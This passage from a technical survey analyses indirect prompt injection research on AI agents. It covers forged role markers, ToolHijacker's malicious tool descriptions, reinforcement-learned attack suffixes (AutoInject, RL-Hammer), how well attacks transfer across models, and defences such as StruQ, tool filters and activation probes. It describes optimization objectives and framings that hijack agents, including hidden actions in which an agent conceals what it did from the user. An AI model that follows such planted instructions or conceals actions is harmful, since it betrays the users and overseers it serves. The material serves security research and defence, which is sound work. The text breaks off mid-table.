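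Stricter filters damage legitimate content. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that removing every character an attacker might use as a delimiter lowers attack success but greatly impairs ordinary tasks, because web addresses and file paths contain many of the same characters. Yang and colleagues tested models on questions about text that contained role markers, as a programmer's documents might. The models answered 2.2% of the questions correctly after a filter had deleted the markers, compared with 59.9% with the researchers' tokenizer method.

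Defences added to the prompt did little against ChatInject. Chang and colleagues tried warning the model about injections, putting delimiters around tool output and repeating the user's request. On Qwen3 and Grok-3, forged templates still succeeded more often than plain injections did with no defence. Two detectors that scan tool output reduced successful attacks, but they discard the whole output if any of it looks suspicious, so the agent often couldn't finish the user's task.

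### Training models to distrust forged markers

Training can change how a model treats the markers. StruQ (structured queries) fine-tunes a model on examples with instructions in both the prompt and the data, teaching it to follow only those in the prompt. *Separator Injection Attack* found it the most effective defence overall on Mistral-7B, though some attacks still succeeded. The paper notes that StruQ suits applications with one fixed task, but people give a general agent many different tasks.

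Resistance to one kind of forgery may not extend to another. Edelman and colleagues first saw this in a very small model they trained from scratch. After ordinary instruction training, the model inferred roles from content. Further training against misleading content made it rely on role markers, but it didn't learn to distinguish real markers from fake ones, so it became vulnerable to forged markers.

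They found the same problem in Qwen3.5-27B, which was initially vulnerable to both forged markers and misleading content. Training it against forged markers did not protect it against misleading content. When it was trained against misleading content instead, its accuracy rose to at most 36.2% on a few kinds of forged marker and did not improve on Qwen's own markers. This could explain how a developer can greatly improve a model's score on familiar injections and still leave it vulnerable to a forged template.

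Edelman and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe to check who the model treats as the speaker while it runs. The software always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can raise an alarm if the probe finds that the model is treating part of that text as the user's words. Asking the model who wrote each passage also worked at first, but Qwen3.5-27B identified only 25% of forgeries when the injection told it to lie.

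The probes were harder to fool and separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly, even though the researchers had trained them on conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks. They need access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a closed model through an API can't add them itself. They detect only impersonation, so they would miss an injection that persuades the model without a false source.

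## Tools with other names and descriptions

The ChatInject experiments changed the role markers around an injection and kept the agent's tools the same. But an attacker who prepares injections on a private copy of a model may never see the victim's tools. The victim's email-sending function may have an unfamiliar name, description and set of parameters.

### The schema is already in the agent's input

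Changing the tools will probably reduce an injection's success less than changing the model. An agent's input already contains the schema of each tool it can use, and the model's training and prompt supply the call syntax. An injection can therefore leave both out and state only a goal.

Suppose a planted text asks an agent to email a certain sentence to a certain address. One agent has a function called `send_email` with the parameters `recipients`, `subject` and `body`. Another has `dispatch_message` with `to`, `title` and `text`. In both cases the model has to match the request to the schema, as it does whenever a user asks for something in ordinary language. Hofer and colleagues give this as part of their explanation for why universal strings transfer to new tasks.

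One of AgentDojo's hand-written injections, which Debenedetti and colleagues call the "important message" attack, uses the same idea. It is disguised as a note from the user, asking the agent to do one thing before returning to the original task. To fill in the template, the attacker needs the user's name, the model's name and a goal, but not the names of the agent's tools.

Optimized text may not need exact names either. In one string that worked on Qwen3-4B, the tokens after the attacker's goal include a fragment that resembles an emailing function's name but doesn't match the real name. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the search had found syntax associated with the intention to use a tool.

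### When stating a goal isn't enough

An agent with no suitable tool can't carry out the attacker's goal. A defence called a tool filter therefore has the model list the tools that the user's task requires, and removes the rest before the agent reads any outside data. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), the filter reduced the success rate of the important-message attack on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 26.5% to 5.7%. With no attack present, the agent completed 65.0% of its ordinary tasks with the filter and 61.9% without it, so removing tools did not visibly hurt its performance. The attacks that still succeeded probably needed the same tools as the user's task. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs a payment function, which can also pay the attacker.

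The choice of tool can also be ambiguous. If one function sends an email immediately and another saves it as a draft for approval, a vague request might lead the model to call either, and only the first helps the attacker. Attackers can name the right function if they know the schemas, but otherwise they have to rely on the tool descriptions being clear.

Unknown argument values are probably a bigger obstacle. An attacker can supply some values in the injection, such as an email address or a bank account number, and these stay the same whichever agent reads them. Other values depend on the victim. One goal in the experiments by Hofer and colleagues is to delete the file with the ID 13, but that ID wouldn't identify the same file in another user's storage. The agent might look up the right ID with another tool, but that adds a step that can fail. It may also ask the user for the missing details,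 as GPT-5 often did.

### Universal strings in an unfamiliar environment

Hofer and colleagues tested how well universal strings work on tasks and tools that played no part in the search. They took the training pairs from the office, banking and Slack environments and kept the travel environment out entirely. They then divided the test results into four groups:

- pairs whose user task and attacker goal were both in the training set
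- pairs with only one of the two in the training set
- pairs with neither, but from a familiar environment
- pairs from the travel environment.

The readable strings that TAP's attacker model wrote still succeeded about 21% of the time in the travel environment, averaged over the two models the researchers ran TAP on, GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B. The rate on GPT-5 was 0%, so if the 21% is a simple average, the rate on Qwen3-4B was about 42%, close to the 45.2% these strings achieved on that model across all environments.

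The injections that made a generic claim of authority may have kept so much of their effect outside the training tasks on Qwen3-4B because such a claim is as relevant to booking a flight as to making a bank transfer. The garbled strings from GCG lost more of their effect outside those tasks on the same model, which suggests that they depended more on the particular contexts in which the search had tested them.

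On GPT-5, the TAP strings did at least as well on new combinations of tasks in the training environments as on the training tasks, but they failed completely in the travel environment. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the strings overfit to the training environments and not to individual tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the failure in the travel environment. The overall success rate on GPT-5 was 4.7%, which implies about 6% in the other three environments. At that rate, the roughly 480 travel runs would have produced about 30 successes. However, those runs used only four strings, and the travel tasks may be harder to hijack on GPT-5. Testing injections built specifically for the travel environment would help show whether they are, but the paper breaks down its single-task results by environment only for Qwen3-4B.

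The attacker in the test also knows more than the word "universal" suggests, writing a new goal for each task with full knowledge of the agent's tool schemas. The results on Qwen3-4B therefore show that the surrounding text can work with unfamiliar tools, but not how well an attacker could choose goals without knowing the agent's tools.

### Does naming the tools help?

AgentDojo also includes a hand-written attack called Tool Knowledge, which names the tools that the agent should call. If knowing the schemas were valuable, this attack should do better than the important-message attack, which states only the goal. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used both as baselines for their own attack, which learns its strings by reinforcement learning. They list the important-message attack as "Important Instructions".

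| Target model | Goal only (Important Instructions) | Tools named (Tool Knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Naming the tools gave no consistent advantage. The attack that named them did clearly worse on both Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The other three differences are small enough to be due to chance. Naming tools appeared to help by more than a fraction of a point only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about eight successes instead of five. That test covered only 144 banking cases, compared with 949 cases for each of the other models, and the model ran behind an additional safety filter from Amazon.

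User task completion rates suggest that the attack failed for different reasons on different models. GPT-4o-mini completed 55.3% of users' tasks when the injection named tools and 38.8% when it stated only the goal, as expected if the model more often ignored the injection that named tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 20.4% when the injection named tools and 27.1% when it stated only the goal, so naming tools disrupted the users' tasks more, even though the attacker succeeded less often.

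The paper doesn't give the wording of Tool Knowledge, so differences other than the tool names may have contributed to the results. Even so, on most of these models, an attacker with the correct tool names did no better than one without them. Leaving the names out is also safer when the target's tools may differ.

### ToolHijacker and the choice of tool

An attacker who can add a tool to the agent's library doesn't have to rely on the tools already there. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that puts the injection in the description of the attacker's own tool. The injection is meant to make the agent choose that tool for a certain kind of task, such as checking the weather.

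The agents in this study choose a tool in two steps. First, a retriever (a model that turns text into vectors) compares the user's request with every tool description and keeps the k closest matches. A language model then reads those k descriptions and picks one tool. The attacker has to get through both steps without seeing the users' requests or the other tools, and without seeing or querying either model.

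The attacker therefore builds a substitute for each unknown part. A language model writes five likely requests, q₁ to q₅. Each request gets a set Tᵢ of four stand-in tools, and the attacker uses other models in place of the victim's retriever and language model. The malicious description has two parts, R for the retriever and S for the language model:

```
R is chosen to maximize  (1/5) Σ Sim( f′(q_i), f′(R + S) )
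S is chosen to maximize  (1/5) Σ 1[ M′ picks the attacker's tool for q_i, with T_i as the alternatives ]
```

Here f′ is the substitute retriever, Sim measures how similar two vectors are, and M′ is the substitute language model. The term 1[…] equals 1 if M′ picks the attacker's tool and 0 otherwise.

Shi and colleagues tested two ways of finding R and S. In the gradient-free version, a language model writes R as a general description of a tool that could handle the five requests. A tree search similar to TAP then improves S. Llama 3.3 70B writes two variations of each current version of S and also serves as the substitute model that chooses among the tools. The search keeps the variations that succeed on the most requests and stops when one succeeds on all five. The gradient-based version swaps individual tokens, using the retriever Contriever and the language model Llama 3 8B. To keep S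 readable, it also penalizes text to which the language model assigns a low probability.

The researchers tested the descriptions in two tool libraries, MetaTool with 199 legitimate tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each library, they chose seven kinds of task and wrote 100 requests per kind, none of which the search had used. The table shows how often the target model chose the attacker's tool.

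| Target model | Gradient-free, MetaTool | Gradient-free, ToolBench | Gradient-based, MetaTool | Gradient-based, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% (source) | 89.0% (source) | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.1% | 77.9% | 100% (source) | 96.0% (source) |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 85.1% | 91.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 78.6% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 88.0% |
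| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.4% | 79.6% | 79.0% | 70.0% |

The gradient-free attack's retention on GPT-4o was about 97% on MetaTool and 96% on ToolBench. The lowest retention in the table was 73%, for transfer from Llama 3 8B to Claude 3 Haiku on ToolBench. These figures are much higher than those for the strings that Hofer and colleagues transferred from Qwen3-4B to other companies' models.

An ablation on one task with GPT-4o shows how much the optimized text contributed. In the gradient-free version, with only R, which describes a relevant tool, the retriever always returned the attacker's tool, but GPT-4o chose it in just 5% of tests. With only S, the retriever returned the tool in 65% of tests and GPT-4o chose it in 63%, so the model almost always chose the tool once it had read S. With both parts, GPT-4o chose it in 99% of tests. In the gradient-based version, S alone succeeded in only 16%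 of tests, although the retriever returned the tool in 99%.

The comparison with other attacks is less informative. The hand-written injections never succeeded more than 33% of the time on GPT-4o, but Shi and colleagues attribute this to the retriever, which seldom returned them. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, succeeded 37.3% of the time on MetaTool and 80.0% on ToolBench, the larger library, where ToolHijacker's advantage over it was only about five points.

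Changing the retriever made almost no difference. In tests on one task, all four retrievers returned the malicious tool every time, and GPT-4o chose it in at least 95% of tests. Retrievers match texts by meaning, so a description that closely matches the task in one retriever is likely to do so in another.

The choice of substitute language model again mattered more for text assembled token by token (the gradient-based version) than for readable text (the gradient-free version). On the same task, gradient-based descriptions optimized on Llama 2 7B succeeded 81.4% of the time on average across eight target models, but only 34% of the time on Llama 3 70B. With Llama 3 8B as the substitute, the average was 96.5%. The gradient-free version averaged at least 94.8% with any of eight substitutes.

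The same pattern appears when the attacker has fewer substitute requests. With only one substitute request, the gradient-based attack succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 98% with seven. The gradient-free attack succeeded at least 92% of the time even with one.

ToolHijacker has to change less of what the agent does than an injection in an email, because the agent has to choose some tool anyway and the attacker's tool appears to do what the user wants. Models fine-tuned with StruQ or the related method SecAlign to ignore instructions in data still chose the attacker's tool in 87% to 99.7% of tests. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the tool descriptions, which make claims about the task and the tool but contain no obvious instruction for the models to ignore.

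The test also ends when the model names a tool, without requiring a valid call or correct arguments. In *A2M*, calls to a malicious tool transferred much better than the attacker's intended result. The high retention rates therefore measure only whether an agent selects an unfamiliar tool, which is one part of an action-targeted injection. The requests in the final test were new, but they covered the same kinds of task as the substitutes.

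### Renaming the tools and keeping the model

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the tool schema. The travel environment has different tasks and data as well as different tools, and ToolHijacker adds a tool of its own. A cleaner test would keep the model, tasks and injection the same and change only the tools' names, descriptions or parameter order. A limited search in October 2026 found no such test of injections planted in tool output.

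The closest is a study of defences by Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026), in *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*. They gave four small open models 172 requests, each of which required one call to the right tool. The attack told the model to call a malicious function instead. One defence replaced the names of the tools with obfuscated ones, and another used a language model to rewrite the descriptions from the tools' code. These are the attack success rates:

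| Model | Original tools | Tools renamed | Descriptions rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 94% | 87% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% | 87% | 57% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Neither change did much to protect any of the models, and renaming the tools made Llama 3.2 considerably more vulnerable. Without an attack, Llama 3.2's share of correct calls also fell from 66% to 48% after the renaming. The model may have relied heavily on meaningful names and, once the legitimate tools lost theirs, taken the injection as the clearest guide to which tool to call.

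These results provide little evidence about whether an injection can make a model call a renamed tool. The attack was in the user's request, not in a tool's output, and it included a full definition of the malicious function, so the model didn't have to match a goal to an existing schema. It is also unclear from the paper whether the defence renamed the malicious function. The renaming also changed the tools' code, which the model could read.

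Rewriting the tool descriptions that contained the attack reduced its success rate to 0% on all four models, but only because the rewriting removed the attack text. An attacker may be able to prepare for milder rewording. *ToolTweak* (2025) uses a language model to write names and descriptions that make agents favour a tool, and instructs the model to write text that stays biased even when someone rewords it to neutralize the bias.

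A cleaner test could use the tool variations from *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in ordinary tool use. The paper gives rules for replacing tool names, rewording descriptions, renaming arguments and shuffling their order. It also adds two or three similar tools as distractors, which would test the ambiguous case. Researchers could apply these rules to AgentDojo's tools and compare injections that state only a goal with ones that use the old names. This would directly measure how much an attacker loses by not knowing the schema. The test would also need a run without attacks, since Llama 3.2's results show that new names alone can impair ordinary tool use.

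## Attack strings learned by reinforcement learning on GPT-5-nano

AutoInject, which Chen and colleagues compared with hand-written injections, trains a small language model to write attack strings by rewarding it when a string works. Strings learned on GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, often worked better on other models than on GPT-5-nano. By contrast, the gradient-built strings from Qwen3-4B rarely worked outside the Qwen family. However, AutoInject's success rate against the same target was 1.7% in one test and 55.8% in another, and the paper doesn't include the baseline needed to show how much the learned text contributed.

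### How AutoInject learns a suffix

AutoInject states the attacker's goal in fixed, readable text and adds a suffix of up to 30 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters writes eight suffixes at a time, and the researchers run the agent once with each. Every suffix earns a reward R. Training then makes the model more likely to write suffixes that beat the rest of their group:

```
advantage of suffix i  =  ( R_i − average R of the group ) / standard deviation of R in the group
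```

If the only reward is for success and all eight suffixes fail, every R is the same and the model learns nothing. AutoInject avoids this by adding a comparison to the reward:

```
R  =  0.7 · (attacker's goal achieved)  +  0.3 · (user's task completed)  +  γ · P(this suffix beats the best so far)
```

GPT-4o-mini estimates the probability in the last term, so one failed suffix can still score higher than another. The weight γ falls from 0.8 to 0.1 during training. The search ends after 260 runs of the agent, or earlier if a suffix achieves the attacker's goal and the agent also completes the user's task.

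For the transfer tests, Chen and colleagues trained on the five pairs of banking task and attacker goal on which AutoInject did best. They used three random seeds per pair, which gave 15 strings. They then added each string, unchanged, to injections for other tasks and models.

### Two tests of transfer

The fixed-goal test combined one banking goal with all 16 banking user tasks. The mixed test used eight pairs of tasks and goals, two from each of AgentDojo's four environments.

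Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with RL-Hammer, an earlier method from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). RL-Hammer trains an attacker model that writes a new injection for each case. The table gives attack success rates for both methods after training on GPT-5-nano, with the standard deviation between runs. Each run uses one string for AutoInject and one trained attacker for RL-Hammer.

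| Target | AutoInject, fixed goal | RL-Hammer, fixed goal | AutoInject, mixed | RL-Hammer, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 ± 9.2% | 22.9 ± 2.9% | 48.3 ± 6.5% | 25.0 ± 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9 ± 5.8% | 4.2 ± 5.9% | 20.0 ± 11.4% | 4.2 ± 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5 ± 3.1% | 2.1 ± 2.9% | 15.0 ± 8.5% | 4.2 ± 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 ± 3.6% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 55.8 ± 14.1% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
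| GPT-5-nano (source) | – | – | 10.0 ± 7.0% | 25.0 ± 0.0% |

In the mixed test, AutoInject's retention on GPT-4o-mini was 483%, which mostly means that GPT-5-nano is harder to attack. Ball et al. and Zhou et al. also saw better transfer from more resistant source models. The strings worked much better on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, so sharing a developer with the source model didn't guarantee good transfer.

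The samples are small. The mixed test had 120 trials per target for AutoInject and 24 for RL-Hammer, so RL-Hammer's 4.2% is a single success. The standard deviations show how much results varied between strings or training runs, but not how much they would change with different pairs. With only eight pairs, each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points.

The comparison may also understate what RL-Hammer can do. Chen and colleagues trained it on 114 banking tasks with a budget of 3,900 queries, or about 34 per task. The settings in Wen and colleagues' own experiments work out to 320 attempts per goal. In the mixed test, all of RL-Hammer's successes on GPT-5-nano came from the two banking pairs, which suggests it had learned to attack little besides banking tasks. AutoInject had also trained only on banking tasks and did better on other tasks, but these results don't show which method would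 transfer better with equal training.

### The user's task often failed

An attack is easier to notice if the agent doesn't finish what the user asked for. In the fixed-goal test, three of the four models completed at least as many user tasks with AutoInject's strings as with no attack. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 34.6%, down from 50.0%.

The mixed test was much more disruptive. GPT-4o-mini completed 37.5% of user tasks, down from 75.0% without an attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 6.7%, down from 50.0%. In at least 37.5% of the Gemini trials, the agent achieved neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal, so the injection often disrupted the agent without benefiting the attacker.

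AutoInject was rewarded for completed user tasks during training, but that part of its training evidently didn't carry over when the tasks and environments changed.

### From 1.7% to 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Both banking pairs in the mixed test were also among the 16 pairs in the fixed-goal test, because they have the same goal. This overlap helps to show where the jump came from. The percentages for the fixed-goal test fit 240 trials (15 strings on each of 16 pairs), and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the goal in only four of them. If it behaved similarly on the two shared pairs in the mixed test, nearly all of its 67 successes there came from the six Slack, travel and office pairs, and its success rate on those six was at least 70%.

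The strings therefore worked on some goals but didn't become more effective in general. They almost never achieved one banking goal, even though six of the 15 came from training on it. A random search run directly on Gemini succeeded on 56.9% of banking pairs, so Gemini doesn't resist all attacks on banking tasks. Something about this particular goal probably made it hard to achieve with transferred strings.

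An appendix to the paper describes a pattern that recurred in the learned strings. Five common suffixes repeat the same word from religious texts, surrounded by unrelated fragments. These are the numbers of pairs, out of 949, on which the best-known version and a near-copy succeeded:

| Model | Most frequent version | Near-copy with one preposition changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 16 |
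| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2 | 3 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable to the pattern, but its 70 pairs are only 7.4% of the benchmark. At that rate, a string would average fewer than one success on eight randomly chosen pairs, whereas the transferred strings averaged between four and five. If these counts come from trying each suffix on every pair, the pattern alone can't explain the jump.

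The appendix doesn't specify whether they do. The researchers may have counted only the pairs for which the attacker model happened to write that suffix during training, in which case the true numbers could be higher. This would also help explain why changing one preposition seems to remove three quarters of the effect on Gemini.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the tokens exploit a link in the models' training data between religious or formal language and compliance. They also offer a simpler explanation for the repetition: the pattern may have come from the Claude-written sample suffixes in the attacker model's prompt. If so, its recurrence is weak evidence that training independently found a weakness shared by many models.

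### How much the suffix adds

Neither transfer test includes the readable text without a suffix, so these pairs have no plain-instruction baseline. The paper also describes the readable text inconsistently. The main text describes it as a direct statement of the goal, but an appendix gives the important-message attack. On the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the direct statement 0.5% of the time and the important-message attack 23.6% of the time, so the suffixes' contribution could look very different depending on which text the researchers used.

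The results on GPT-4o-mini are another reason for caution. The standard deviation in the mixed test was 6.5 points, or about half a pair, so nearly all 15 strings succeeded on three to five of the eight pairs. If each string had an independent 48.3% chance on every pair, the standard deviation would be about 18 points. The strings therefore probably succeeded on largely the same pairs. This could be because the goal and the readable text mattered more than the particular suffix, or because all 15 suffixes had a similar effect.

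Testing the same eight pairs with no suffix and with a random suffix would distinguish between these explanations. Without those tests, AutoInject's results show that complete injections can transfer from GPT-5-nano, but not that the learned tokens cause the transfer.

### What RL-Hammer's own tests found

Wen and colleagues' experiments include a plain baseline, which is close to zero on the closed models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker and used 510 InjecAgent cases, 310 of them for training and 100 for the final test. The reward depended on whether the target model ran the attacker's tool with the correct parameters.

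Training directly on a robust model failed because the attacker never succeeded and so never earned a reward. Training on an easy model first didn't solve the problem, because the resulting attacker still got almost no rewards on GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues therefore trained each attacker on an easy model and a robust one together, with partial credit for fooling either. The easy model was Llama 3.1 8B. These are the success rates on the test cases, with the training model's own result in bold:

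| Robust model used in training | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B only) | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | **98%** | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 59% | 5% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini | 80% | 63% | **72%** | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 63% | 0% | **92%** | 10% |
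| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 26% | 0% | 24% | **77%** |

Transfer again depended heavily on direction. An attacker trained on GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-4o, but one trained on GPT-4o succeeded only 1% of the time on GPT-5. No attacker succeeded more than 1% of the time on GPT-5 without training on it.

Sharing a function-calling format was neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to transfer. The attacker trained on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 89% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, although Anthropic and OpenAI use different formats. The attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded on GPT-5, although the researchers used OpenAI's tool-calling feature for both. The learned injections were readable English requests with no call syntax.

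InjecAgent made this easier than it would be in a real agent because, as Wen and colleagues note, the model could choose between only two tools, the one the user needed and the one the attacker wanted. They also trained attackers on AgentDojo, where the full set of tools was available, and those attacks succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the user made the attacker's request directly, these models completed it 63% and 40% of the time, so the attacks came fairly close to the limit of what the models could do. But the AgentDojo results are for the models the attackers were trained against, and Wen and colleagues didn't test transfer between models there.

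### Reusing a string and reusing an attacker

Once AutoInject has found an attack string, the attacker can add the same string to any number of injections without running another model. Whether the string works on a new target depends on how that target responds to those exact tokens.

RL-Hammer reuses a trained attacker model, which reads each goal and writes new text for it. This transfers a way of writing injections. A fixed string can't adapt to a new goal, so high transfer for an attacker model doesn't imply high transfer for a string, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues compare the two kinds of reuse.

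Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer often learned to put the same opening and closing sentences around every goal, though the wording differed between random seeds. They point out that someone could then copy those sentences and discard the attacker model.

The attackers in *Climbing the Hill*, from September 2026, adapt more fully. Each receives the user's exact request, the attacker's goal and a description of where the injection will appear. In the paper's example, the most advanced attacker rewrites the user's request as a numbered list and puts the attacker's goal first. This injection would make little sense with another request. That limits its use in a real attack, because someone who plants text on a public web page usually doesn't know what a user will ask an agent to do.

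### Learning from a series of harder models

*Climbing the Hill* addresses the same lack of rewards that Wen and colleagues encountered. Training an attacker directly on GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra produced no successful attacks, and neither did RL-Hammer's combination of an easy model and a robust one. The researchers instead trained one attacker on GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. They used the GitHub tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 cases that also covers shopping and daily life.

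This attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra before it trained on Luna. Afterwards, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough to begin training on Terra. The finished attacker succeeded on its first try against Terra 18.3% of the time. AutoInject's targets were all models from 2024 and 2025, so its results don't show whether strings from GPT-5-nano would work on the models of late 2026.

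The attacker's success also depended on which model its training began with. When training began with GPT-4o-mini, the attacker later succeeded on 1.4% of Luna cases within ten tries, compared with 87.5% when it began with GPT-5-nano. The GPT-4o-mini attacker had learned to order the agent, in capital letters, to abandon the user's task, while the GPT-5-nano attacker presented its goal as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Hofer and colleagues saw a similar difference between injections that worked on Qwen3-4B and those that worked on GPT-5.

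The researchers then tested the Terra attacker on models it had never trained on:

| Target on AgentDyn | Success at the first try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (last training model) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with training against injections | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
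| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

A fixed hand-written attack had a success rate of 0% on five of the six new targets and 3.6% on the Qwen model, so nearly all of the trained attacker's success came from what it had learned. However, its overall success rates include the GitHub tasks used in training, and much of its apparent transfer to GPT-6-Luna depended on those tasks. On that model, it succeeded 48.2% of the time on GitHub tasks, 14.4% on daily-life tasks and 2.4% on shopping tasks.

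An attacker that occasionally succeeds on a new model can also be trained further on that model. Further training on Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's first-try success rate there from 14.2% to 61.9%. The same attacker then succeeded 45.4% of the time on Muse Spark 1.3 without additional training, although Meta had reported that the new version was more resistant to injections.

### A new benchmark, but perhaps similar software

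AutoInject's transfer tests used different target models and tasks, but all of them ran in AgentDojo, so they provide no evidence about transfer to other agent frameworks.

*Climbing the Hill* comes closer by moving attackers from AgentDyn to AgentDojo without retraining. The attacker that finished training on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded against Luna 41.7% of the time on the first try, and the one that finished on GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded against Terra 10.4% of the time. Results varied widely between environments, with the Terra attacker succeeding 57.1% of the time in Slack but only 3.4% in the office environment. Each attacker faced the last model it had trained on, so this part of the study tested new tasks and tools but not new models.

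It may not have tested very different software either. The user in the paper's AgentDyn example is named Emma Johnson, as is the user in AgentDojo's important-message attack, and AgentDyn's default attack has the same name as AgentDojo's. The two benchmarks may share much of their code, in which case moving between them changes the agent framework very little.

Chen and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which broke AgentDojo's pipeline because the benchmark requires the agent to act at once. A commercial assistant could pass the question on to the user, who could then refuse the action.

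## Human-written injections across thirteen models

AutoInject and RL-Hammer learn injections by trial and error, and people can do the same by hand. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest for this, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described the contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* and reran its successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on each of the others at least 44% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, almost never worked on Opus 4.5.

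### How the Arena worked

Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine developers. They chose among 41 scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 with a coding agent, and 8 in which the agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, and one piece of outside data has a gap for the attacker's text. In one scenario, the user has asked about urgent emails, and the attacker writes part of a marketing email. The attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

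Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to cause, though they didn't see the full tool schemas. The harmful actions also resembled what the agent was already doing, unlike most of those in AgentDojo. However, participants could plant only one text per conversation and couldn't respond to what the agent did.

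Most scenarios required an attack to stay hidden as well as cause a harmful action. In 32 scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model checked that the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. Seven scenarios tested only the action and two only the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. When Opus 4.5 carried out the action, only about 24% of attempts passed that check. The Arena's success rates are therefore lower than a test of the action alone, such as AgentDojo's, would give.

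In total, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 main scenarios on Opus 4.5 and in all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan left four pilot scenarios out of these figures.

### Rerunning 2,679 attacks

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack on all 13 contest models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't write out its reasoning. They kept the user's task, the tools and the injected text the same, but the tokenizer, chat template and function-calling format could change with the model.

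| Target model | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a transfer rate of 15–50% for an earlier Gray Swan contest. Opus 4.5 is well below that range, and Qwen3 VL is at the top of it.

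The figures also include attacks rerun on the model they were originally used against, which inflates the transfer rate to Opus 4.5. The set contains 44 attacks originally used against Opus 4.5, and at least half of them worked on it again. Without those 44, the success rate on Opus 4.5 is at most about 1.7%.

Averages over the whole set mostly describe attacks from weaker models, which supplied more of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed 344, for example. Separating the attacks by source gives a very different picture:

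| Source of the attacks | On Claude Opus 4.5 | On the other models |
|---|---|---|
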